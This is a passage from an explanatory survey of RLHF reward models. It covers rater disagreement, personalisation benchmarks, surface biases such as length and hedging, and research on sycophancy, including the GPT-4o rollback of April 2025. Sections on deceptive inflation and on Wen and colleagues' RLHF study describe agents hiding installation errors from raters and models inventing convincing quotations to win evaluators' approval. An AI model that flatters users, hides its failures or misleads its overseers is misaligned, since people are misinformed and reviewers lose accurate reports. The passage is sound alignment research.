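The distributional model did worse than the ordinary one when the researchers ranked answers by their average score. It did better only when they used the score that an answer would exceed 99 per cent of the time, which penalises answers with conflicting labels. The researchers could also detect the conflict in the data from the models. In the version with a mean and standard deviation, the text accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77 per cent on the harmlessness data,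 but only 53 per cent on the two combined.

Pessimistic scoring favours answers that no group strongly dislikes. That is appropriate for handling harmful requests, but in matters of taste it could favour bland answers over ones some people would love. The spread also does not show why labels conflict.

### What kind of data would reveal the disagreement

Raters may split evenly between two responses because they waver, because they firmly disagree, or because they have no preference but must pick one. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, point out that each cause calls for a different remedy: averaging out the noise, personalising the model, or asking for more information. They prove that these causes cannot be distinguished from anonymous two-way choices, which show only the overall balance of opinion.

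Developers could improve data collection by letting raters say that they have no preference and by asking some raters the same question twice. If a pair splits raters 73–27, two different raters disagree 39 per cent of the time. A rater's second answer will also differ from the first 39 per cent of the time if all raters waver equally, but never if every rater has a firm preference. This method assumes that raters do not simply repeat an answer they remember, which would make them look firmer than they are. Saravanan and colleagues tested this method only on simulated data, with 512 anonymous labels per question, far more than real datasets provide.

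*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows why choices between two options may not reveal what each group of raters wants, even when we know that the raters firmly disagree. If half the raters have one set of tastes and the other half have exactly the opposite, every pair splits 50–50, just as it would if no rater had a preference.

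Asking raters to choose among three responses can distinguish these populations. Suppose that half the raters give a blunt, a neutral and a gushing reply scores of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half give them −2, 0 and 2. The raters still split evenly on every pair. But if they pick the best of the three under the usual softmax formula, the blunt and gushing replies each get 44 per cent of the choices and the neutral one gets 12 per cent. Indifferent raters would choose each reply a third of the time.

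Chidambaram and colleagues apply a general version of this result from econometrics. If enough anonymous raters each choose once from three or more responses, their choices determine the whole distribution of tastes. The theorem assumes that a rater's score is a weighted sum of known features of the response, that responses vary enough in all of those features, and that raters' tastes do not affect which responses they see. It also rules out distributions with too many extremely strong tastes. Choices between two responses can also work if each rater is identified and makes many varied choices, but the number needed grows with the number of features.

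Longer rankings can show which groups of raters exist, but developers sometimes discard this information by splitting the rankings into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Splitting them avoids the errors that near-identical responses cause.

In practice, three-way choices have brought only modest gains so far. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated raters with three personality types, two of them exact opposites, and collected one choice from each rater. Their algorithm estimates the probability that each rater belongs to each type, trains a separate policy for each type, then repeats both steps. Moving from two-way to three-way choices raised accuracy from 51.5 to 58.4 per cent for one of the opposed types and from 55.0 to 58.4 per cent for the other, but lowered it from 65.1 to 63.4 per cent for the third. Policies trained with the raters' true types reached between 71 and 77 per cent.

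### Can reward models adapt to different people?

Two benchmarks from 2026 test how well existing reward models adapt to particular users. For *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) took prompts from public datasets and had language models write four responses to each, varying in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then rewrote each prompt four times, keeping the underlying task the same, so that each response was the best fit for one version. A good reward model should change its ranking to match the version it is given. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery calls for a terse, formal answer, while a request for an explanation at a safety workshop for teenagers calls for a chatty one. Zhou and Li also checked that answers to maths and coding problems were correct.

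Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models. The best accuracy on pairs was 69.97 per cent (guessing would score 50), from an 8-billion-parameter model in the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. The best accuracy at choosing one response from four was 49.27 per cent (guessing would score 25), from a much larger Qwen3 language model that ranked all four at once. The Qwen3 model gave the same ranking for three paraphrases of a request only 16 per cent of the time, and the Skywork model 58 per cent. Hidden context cannot explain these errors, because the prompt conveys what the user wants. However, language models wrote both the requests and the responses, so the benchmark may not reflect how real users express their preferences.

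*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests preferences that users don't state in their questions. It uses 2,830 questions from different users, each with a list of points that the user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a preferred answer that covered those points and a rejected answer that avoided them. Human graders gave the preferred answers about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's criteria and the rejected ones about 1.5. The answers were closer in general quality, with the preferred ones averaging between 4.9 and 5.0 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness and the rejected ones between 4.3 and 4.7.

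In the main test, reward models received the question and answers but no information about the user. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 72 to 76 per cent accuracy depending on the subject. If the preferences had been purely personal, it should have scored about 50 per cent. Ma and colleagues attribute the higher score to overlap between what individual users want and what most people would consider a good answer. The gap in general quality may also have helped. When the researchers gave Gemini the user's criteria, its accuracy rose to between 98 and 99 per cent. The hard part is therefore working out what a user wants, at least when one answer was deliberately written to ignore it.

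Giving standard reward models the user's past posts made them less accurate. When a separate model first turned the posts into a list of likely criteria, the reward models generally regained the lost accuracy and often improved slightly. Reward models designed for personalisation did not do better overall. One of them, VPL, which infers a hidden variable for each user, improved from 67.3 to 70.5 per cent on lifestyle questions when it received the user's profile. But among the models that Ma and colleagues fine-tuned, a small Bradley–Terry reward model without that information scored highest in every subject. The comparison puts the personalised methods at a disadvantage because the benchmark has only one question per user, and some of these methods normally learn from several choices by the same user.

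### One score or many?

A single pooled score is simpler because developers can train and test one policy and need no personal data. For many prompts, the best answer is also the same for everyone. But pooling is still a choice about whose preferences count. Developers who pool labels are choosing the Borda count, even if they don't know it. The Stanford course text *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* argues that every technical decision in preference learning, including whom to ask, is also a decision about fairness.

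Developers can also identify groups of raters and train one policy that limits the harm to the worst-served group. Chidambaram and colleagues tried this on simulated raters based on opinion polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. They measured how much less reward each group received than it would from a policy trained for it alone. The largest shortfall for any group was 1.73 with their method, 3.18 with ordinary DPO, and 3.54 with a random choice among the groups' separate policies. Protecting the worst-served group may lower the average, so this approach also involves a judgement about fairness.

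Personalised reward models avoid much of this compromise. The chatbot could tell poorer students about the Pell Grant and leave it out for others. The main objection is that people's choices reflect their beliefs as well as their needs. Someone who believes a false health claim may prefer answers that repeat it. Under a pooled score, other raters can outvote that person. A personalised reward model would learn the preference as readily as a taste for short answers, and the policy would then reinforce the belief. Asking the person twice would not expose the problem, because false beliefs can be as stable as tastes. Saravanan and colleagues state that they do not claim all lasting disagreement reflects legitimate differences in values.

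One response is to personalise style and relevance while holding every answer to the same standard of accuracy, as both benchmarks roughly do. This works well for the definition of armed robbery, but it is harder to apply to political or religious questions, where people disagree about which claims are facts. Pooling doesn't guarantee accuracy either, because if most raters share a false belief, a pooled reward model will give higher scores to answers that repeat it, whoever the user is.

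## What does a reward model learn when raters are misled?

A rater can follow the Bradley–Terry formula, want exactly what every other rater wants, and still choose the worse response because it looks better. A reward model trained on such choices makes no modelling error, but the labels it correctly predicts are wrong. Testing on held-out pairs does not reveal the problem, because the same raters labelled those pairs and made the same mistakes. Collecting more labels of the same kind only makes the model's estimate of the wrong score more precise.

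*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts how often users will give a chatbot's replies a "Love" reaction. The predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.95 across ten past updates to the chatbot. The developers still advise against using the model's score alone, because it mainly captures positive tone.

### Sycophancy in preference data

The best-studied case is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's false belief or praises weak work to win approval. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When the researchers challenged correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

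"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" examined whether preference labels might be responsible for sycophancy, using 15,000 response pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's views. A logistic regression then predicted the rater's choice from these features alone. It was right on 71.3 per cent of held-out pairs, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, but truthfulness also helped a response win.

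Sharma and colleagues also showed crowd-workers a misconception with two replies, one that corrected it and explained why it was wrong, and one that agreed with it persuasively. The workers, who could not look anything up, usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. Flattery is unlikely to explain why some preferred the agreeing reply, because someone else had supposedly written the prompt. Those workers probably either shared the misconception or could not tell which reply was true.

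Agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong, and the regression did not separate cases where the user was wrong from cases where the user was right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated them in three datasets, using a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more with the user's claim than the other response did, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

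| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement was much stronger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. This weakens the simple explanation that models learn flattery from raters who like it. However, Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a reward model trained on many cases of deserved agreement could learn to reward agreement in general. They did not test this by training reward models on the data.

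The large figure for Chatbot Arena may depend on who labels the responses. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that sycophancy will be worse when the person who writes a prompt also judges the responses, because that person often holds the mistaken belief in the prompt. Arena visitors vote on answers to their own prompts. Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values, shows a slight preference for responses that correct the mistake. These figures fit the conjecture, but the datasets differ in many other ways.

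### How a slight bias in labels grows

Even a weak preference for agreement can change a policy a great deal. Suppose raters choose an agreeing reply over a correction 55 per cent of the time. The learned reward gap is then log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If the reference model gives each reply half the time, the trained policy agrees 60 per cent of the time when β is 0.5 and 88 per cent when β is 0.1. The damage is limited if the reference model already strongly favours the correction. If it agreed only 1 per cent of the time, training with β at 0.1 would raise that to about 7 per cent.

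Shapira and colleagues work out which labels produce such a gap. When Bradley–Terry fits the raters' choices exactly, agreeing replies get a higher average reward than corrections if the log odds of choosing agreement have a positive average over all pairings of an agreeing reply with a correction. Corrections can therefore score higher even when a majority favours agreement in most pairings. For example, if raters favour agreement 55 to 45 in nine pairings out of ten but reject it 99 to 1 in the tenth, the average is −0.28. In tests with public reward models, agreeing replies had the higher average score for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts that stated a false belief.

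### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers also collect labels from users, the people a sycophantic reply flatters. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment in which people imagined themselves in scenarios and read an AI system's reply. Sycophantic replies raised their ratings of response quality by 0.63 points, from a baseline of about 4.9, and made them more likely to use the system again. The same replies raised their belief that they were in the right by 2.08 points and lowered their willingness to make amends by 1.34.

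On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. It finished the release the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

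OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), gave more detail. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including new ways to use feedback and memory. One of the changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

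OpenAI did not publish the weights of these signals, so this example of how it can happen uses invented numbers. Suppose a candid answer beats a flattering one by 1 point on the primary signal and loses by 2 points on thumbs ratings. If the primary signal has 80 per cent of the weight and thumbs ratings have the rest, the candid answer wins by 0.4 points. If the primary signal's weight falls to 60 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 0.2 points, even though the primary signal still ranks the two correctly.

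OpenAI also said that memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models and found that placing a matching user profile just before a question made all of them more likely to agree when they should not. The average increase was 7 percentage points.

The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, the fixed tests it runs before release, but none of those used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, comparing the update with the old version by giving it to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, so the test measured much the same approval that had helped to distort the training. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released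 it because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behavioural problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, offer some users an optional early trial and announce each update's known limitations. OpenAI did not commit in either account to dropping thumbs ratings as a reward. In the first, it said it would change its use of feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help with flattery that users soon tire of, but it may not help when users stay satisfied with a false belief for years.

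### Raters who see the report but not the work

ChatGPT's users could read the whole reply, but when a model acts as an agent, running commands or searching the web, people don't see much of its work. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what RLHF does when raters see only part of what happened. They assume that raters form beliefs about the rest and choose according to the value they expect.

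In the main example, an agent installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. Raters see only a log. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages, which makes the log of a failed CUDA installation identical to the log of an agent that stopped after the driver. Suppose raters who see such a log think there is a 50 per cent chance of a hidden failure.

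| What the agent did after installing the driver | What the log shows | True value | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed CUDA | Two successes | 11 | 11 |
| Stopped | One success | 1 | −2 |
| Failed to install CUDA and reported it | One success, one error | −4 | −4 |
| Failed to install CUDA and hid it | One success | −5 | −2 |

The silent log scores −2, the average of 1 and −5. Hiding a failure is the worst of the four outcomes, yet it scores 2 points more than admitting one, so raters would choose it 88 per cent of the time. If the installation works half the time, an agent that reports errors has a true average reward of 3.5, and one that hides them has 3. The reward model scores them at 3.5 and 4.5, so training favours the agent that hides errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. It requires only that raters overestimate work they cannot see, not that the agent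 intends to deceive them.

In this example, training stops favouring an agent that hides errors only when raters put the chance of a hidden failure above 83 per cent. But suspicious raters also punish honest agents. Suppose the installation has only a 10 per cent chance of working, so the agent should stop, and raters who see a silent log are 90 per cent sure that it hides a failure. Stopping then scores −4.4, while trying and reporting the result scores −2.5. Training therefore favours an agent that attempts an installation it should skip, just to show raters that it isn't hiding a failure. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. They prove that if observations involve no randomness and the truly best policy does not get the highest learned score, the highest-scoring policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The same result applies to DPO.

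Developers could try to correct for what raters believe about the work they don't see. In four simulated settings, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version given the raters' beliefs found it in three, once by luck. It failed in the case in the table because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the labels determine only an average of the two cases' values. A reward model can therefore fit every label perfectly and still reward error suppression far too highly.

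### Does RLHF train models to mislead people?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect with human evaluators. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the question-answering task, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded the programming model only for passing the two easiest tests, which imitated the quick checks people had run in a pilot study.

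The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question and could consult the story, and 10 programming students, who had ten minutes per program and could run it. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an output was produced before or after RLHF. The last column of the table covers only questions that the models got wrong both before and after training.

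| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely improved. Evaluators judging the first model after training did worse than chance, although they used their full three minutes. Its arguments had become more consistent and its invented quotations more convincing. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward instead, accuracy rose and wrong outputs misled people far less often.

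They presented this as an unintended result of ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, arguing that major bugs made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training code cut them to 482, so the model usually lacked the information it needed to answer. The reward models' input left out the stories entirely, so they could score an argument only on whether it sounded right. In the critics' own runs of the original code, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98 per cent of the time.

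Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena experiment with a model that could read whole stories, gave the reward model the text too, and asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose along with the reward. When they removed the text, accuracy fell sharply, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so missing text cannot be the whole explanation. They did not repeat the human evaluations, the experiment with the specialised reward model or the programming experiment, in which truncation removed part of about 30 per cent of the problem descriptions.

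The original researchers replied that many developers with limited computing power also cut off long inputs. They had withheld the stories from the specialised reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long document. They still described the effect as unintended, but accepted that people could disagree about what counts as unintended.

The criticism undermines the claim that a standard pipeline produces this effect, and the numbers should not be read as estimates for commercial models. But the finding about people survives the criticism, because the evaluators had the full stories and still approved many more wrong answers after training. A reward model that sees the argument but not the story also fits what Lang and colleagues describe, and developers of agents may create the same conditions without any bug. The critics accept that optimising for human feedback creates an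 incentive to mislead.

### What better labels can fix

Asking more people helps when their mistakes are independent and each person is right more often than not. If each rater has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, a majority of five is wrong 16 per cent of the time. But if a persuasive falsehood fools each rater 60 per cent of the time, a majority of five is wrong 68 per cent of the time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) warns that shared working conditions can push many raters in the same direction, and checking whether they agree will not remove that bias. Using raters who did not write the prompts might reduce sycophancy, if Shapira and colleagues' conjecture is right.

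Checking tools can help with shared mistakes, depending on what they show. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked facts more accurately with an AI assistant. They relied on it too much when it displayed its verdict, confidence and explanation, and trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. Critiques written by a model carry the same risk of overreliance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) warns that raters may always defer to an assistant that explains itself persuasively, which would defeat the purpose of asking a person.

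A lie detector could also flag suspicious answers for raters to review. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* reports that such a detector can fail when the data it screens differ from the data it was trained on, flagging too many honest answers for anyone to review them all. Wen and colleagues tried to detect flawed programs with a classifier based on a model's internal activity. It did little better than chance on programs from their own model, although a similar method had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them.

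Replacing human raters with an AI judge removes their mistakes but can introduce the same bias through the judge's instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading criteria for desirable qualities such as supportiveness. The criteria for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small model separately on each of 20 such sets of criteria. On average, it wrongly agreed with users 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent when the criteria favoured the opposite qualities. The researchers chose qualities that seemed likely to cause sycophancy, so typical criteria may do less harm.

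Developers can also leave the labels unchanged and correct the score. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making a policy more sycophantic than its reference model. In the earlier example with two replies, this penalty equals the learned gap of 0.2. But the penalty should apply only when the user is wrong, so developers need to know which prompts contain false beliefs. They also need an agreement detector that the policy cannot learn to evade.

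None of these methods gives raters information that the log leaves out. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap judgements based on the log with a few expensive ones in which raters inspect everything the agent did. They also suggest letting raters question the model about its work, which would require a reliable way to find out what information the model has.

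## Which surface features do reward models mistake for quality?

Even when raters judge correctly, their labels do not show why they chose a response. If the better response in a pair is usually the longer one, a reward model can predict many of the labels from length alone, and it will then give high scores to long, bad responses. Researchers call such a feature spurious because it correlates with preferred responses in the data but does not make a response better.

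### Telling a spurious feature from a useful one

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, formally define the problem by dividing the features of a response into generalisable ones, which carry the qualities people want, and spurious ones, which don't affect the true reward. In the training data, the spurious features also correlate with the chosen responses, so a model can lower its loss by using them. To detect this, we would need a second dataset in which the generalisable features have the same distribution but the spurious ones no longer correlate with the chosen responses. A reward model that relied on the spurious features would rank far fewer of the new pairs correctly.

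The definition is hard to apply because nobody can list all the generalisable features of a good answer. A longer answer may be padded, or it may cover a point the shorter one omits. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) gave ten language models the text of each response in HH-RLHF along with four simple measurements: its length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt, and whether it was a refusal. With the text alone, the models scored below 0.74 at separating chosen from rejected responses, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the measurements added, the best model scored 0.84. Surface features therefore carry information about what people prefer, and a correlation between length and reward does not by itself show that a reward model is at fault.

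A fair test has to change the surface feature while holding quality fixed. This is easiest in mathematics, where researchers can check whether an answer is correct and then lengthen it or add a hedge.

### Length

Early users of RLHF noticed that it made responses longer, but mostly dismissed this as a side effect of PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues traced it to the reward models. They trained policies on three datasets: WebGPT, which has human judgements of answers to open questions; Stack, which ranks technical answers by upvotes; and RLCD, which contains synthetic conversations. To isolate the effect of length, they sorted responses into groups of similar length and compared rewards before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, the average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2 per cent of the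 gain in reward remained once length was held constant. The figure was 27 per cent for RLCD and 53 per cent for Stack.

Singhal and colleagues then discarded the reward model and rewarded the policy only for approaching a target length. AI judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56 per cent of the time on WebGPT, compared with 58 per cent for ordinary RLHF. On the other two datasets, the length-only reward did slightly better than the learned one. The judges may have favoured long answers, but that cannot fully explain the results. When the researchers picked the longest of eight responses from the starting model, the judges preferred it only 48 per cent of the time on WebGPT, even though it was longer on average than the answers from length-only training. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty kept the policy from adding repetitive filler, so it had to become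 more descriptive to reach the target length. If so, the length reward worked partly by making the answers better.

The preference data only mildly favoured longer responses, which won 55.7 per cent of comparisons in WebGPT, 59.6 per cent in Stack and 63.1 per cent in RLCD. Yet among eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. The correlation was strongest for WebGPT, where the imbalance was weakest. When the researchers removed pairs from WebGPT until long and short responses won equally often, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, which suggests that the model had learned little about those answers apart from their length.

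Newer reward models behave differently. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one from 2023 built on DeBERTa, a small text-reading model. For each problem in GSM8K, a public set of grade-school maths questions, they had a Llama model write 100 solutions and kept one correct and one incorrect. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then rewrote each correct solution at greater length without changing the answer, raising the average to 477 words. An unbiased reward model should score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often, whether it sees the short or the long version.

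| Reward model | Concise correct answer beats incorrect one | Verbose correct answer beats incorrect one | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (points) | Sides with the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 | 63.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 | 43.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 | 23.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 | 58.3% |
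| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 | 30.8% |

(The last two columns come from separate tests of hedging and of agreement with the user.)

The DeBERTa model could not tell correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, so its score of 83.7 per cent in the second column reflects length rather than correctness. The four newer models lost between 7.5 and 25 percentage points when the correct answer was verbose. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the old preference for long responses, which appears to have created the opposite bias. Some of the drop might also come from mistakes introduced in the rewriting, since a longer solution has more places to go wrong.

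A simple correlation would have missed this reversal. Across RewardBench 2, a benchmark with many kinds of prompt, the newer models still tended to give longer responses higher scores, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. Those responses also differed in quality, which may explain part of the correlation. The direction of the bias can also depend on the task. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models and AI judges on everyday questions and reported a 60.1 per cent preference for the more verbose of two responses.

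### Formatting, jargon and vagueness

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures formatting by counting line breaks, exclamation marks and the double asterisks that produce bold text. To test for format bias, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, removed a given format from responses that contained it, creating 200 otherwise identical pairs per format. FsfairX, a Bradley–Terry reward model, scored the version with bold text higher in 95.5 per cent of pairs and the version with a list higher in 68.5 per cent, but favoured emojis in only 15 per cent. GPT-4 Turbo, acting as a judge, favoured all six formats tested, in 76 to 90 per cent of pairs.

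Zhang and colleagues treat 50 per cent as the unbiased result, which assumes that formatting has no value, but a list can make instructions easier to follow. Bharadwaj and colleagues used human preferences as the standard instead. They had GPT-4o rewrite a response to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to remove that feature. Comparing the two rewrites avoids mistaking the effects of GPT-4o's wording for effects of the feature. Three people judged each pair, with 100 pairs per feature.

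The reward models chose the version with a list or similar structure 89.5 per cent of the time. People favoured it nearly as much, and the models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15 per cent of these pairs, so by this standard their strong preference for lists is barely a fault. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with the majority on more than half the pairs. The jargon-filled version of a sentence about exercise and blood pressure, for example, uses the term "hemodynamic homeostasis". The vague version of another answer lists benefits of exercise for weight, health and well-being without explaining how they come about. Averaged over all five features in the study (structure, jargon, vagueness, length and flattery), the presence of a feature correlated at −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices.

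Human preference is also an imperfect standard, since people can prefer responses that are flattering or confidently wrong. Checking responses for correctness avoids that problem but only works for questions with known answers.

### Confident wording

Hedging is harder to judge than length, because a correct answer that expresses doubt is slightly less useful than one that does not. Fein and colleagues therefore specify that a direct correct answer should score at least as high as a hedged correct one, a hedged correct answer at least as high as a hedged incorrect one, and a direct incorrect answer lowest. A reward model may penalise hedging on a correct answer, but not so much that a confident wrong answer scores higher.

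One study tested five reward models on questions from four public test sets, comparing "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On the maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B, which scored highest of the five on RewardBench 2, scored the hedged correct answer above the direct incorrect one only 26.5 per cent of the time.

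The penalty sometimes applied even when the reward model had ranked an incorrect answer first, which makes it harder to defend. On maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B always scored the direct wording of the correct answer higher, whether or not it had ranked the correct answer first. The Allen Institute's model did better on one set of general-knowledge questions, favouring direct wording 84.6 per cent of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly and 23.5 per cent when it had not.

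In a related test, Fein and colleagues appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and recorded which label earned the highest reward. A well-calibrated reward model would favour "high" mainly on questions it could answer. The correlation between the favoured label and the model's own correctness ranged from 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B to almost zero for DeBERTa. Training a policy against the models with the lowest correlations would do little to teach it to express doubt only when doubt is warranted.

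### The position of the answer and the user's opinion

Fein and colleagues found that the order in which a prompt lists possible answers affects reward models' scores. They moved the correct option through positions A to D in multiple-choice questions, and also put it first or last in a sentence such as "The answer is either…". DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the other four models favoured the first over the last. This bias differs from favouring whichever response comes first in a pair, which an ordinary reward model cannot do because it scores each response separately.

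The effect varied greatly by subject. In the sentence format, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy on maths questions differed by 24.3 percentage points between the first and last positions. The difference was 1.8 points on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and zero on a third test set. A developer who checked only academic questions could miss the model's position bias.

To measure agreement with the user, the researchers added "I think the answer is…" to the question. They kept only questions that the reward model answered correctly without the suggestion, so a preference for a wrong suggestion could not be explained by the model's inability to identify the right answer. The five models still preferred the wrong answer in between 24 per cent of cases (Skywork-Qwen-8B) and 63 per cent (DeBERTa).

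A user's opinion, unlike the position of an option, is often useful evidence. When the Allen Institute's model had originally got an MMLU question wrong, a correct suggestion from the user led it to the right answer 82.6 per cent of the time, compared with 45.2 per cent for Skywork-Qwen-8B. But the Allen Institute's model also switched from correct answers to wrong suggestions more often, at 50 per cent compared with 21.9 per cent. How much weight a reward model should give the user's opinion depends on how often users are right, which differs between a doctor asking about a drug and a pupil guessing at a sum. Fein and colleagues removed much of the effect of length or hedging with a simple adjustment to the reward model's internal activity, but the same adjustment could not reduce harmful agreement without losing helpful agreement or causing other problems.

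### Familiar styles and inherited values

Reward models may also respond to the style of a particular language model. To measure this, Fein and colleagues collected 4,800 responses written by 24 models and calculated each response's probability under ten other language models, some of them related to the reward models. They counted a response as close to one of the ten models' style if that model assigned it a much higher probability than the rest did. They then correlated this closeness with the reward.

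The average strength of the correlation was only about 0.1, but it was stronger for some styles. All five reward models gave higher scores to text resembling the output of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Skywork-Llama-8B gave lower scores to text resembling that of Llama 2's smallest chat model, with a correlation of −0.21. This is weaker evidence than the maths tests because it does not hold quality fixed. Qwen2.5 is a newer and stronger model than Llama 2, so responses that resemble its output may actually be better.

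Reward models inherit some preferences from the language model they are built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten reward models score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In an earlier study, a reward model built on Google's Gemma had scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama had scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The new study found the same divide across 54 versions of the question, with Llama-based models ranking words about individual achievement higher and Gemma-based models ranking words about relationships higher.

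The researchers found matching differences in the original language models, before any preference training. They then trained their own reward models from both starting points with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. In these experiments, largely removing it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs, and even then a gap remained between reward models built on Qwen and those built on the other two.

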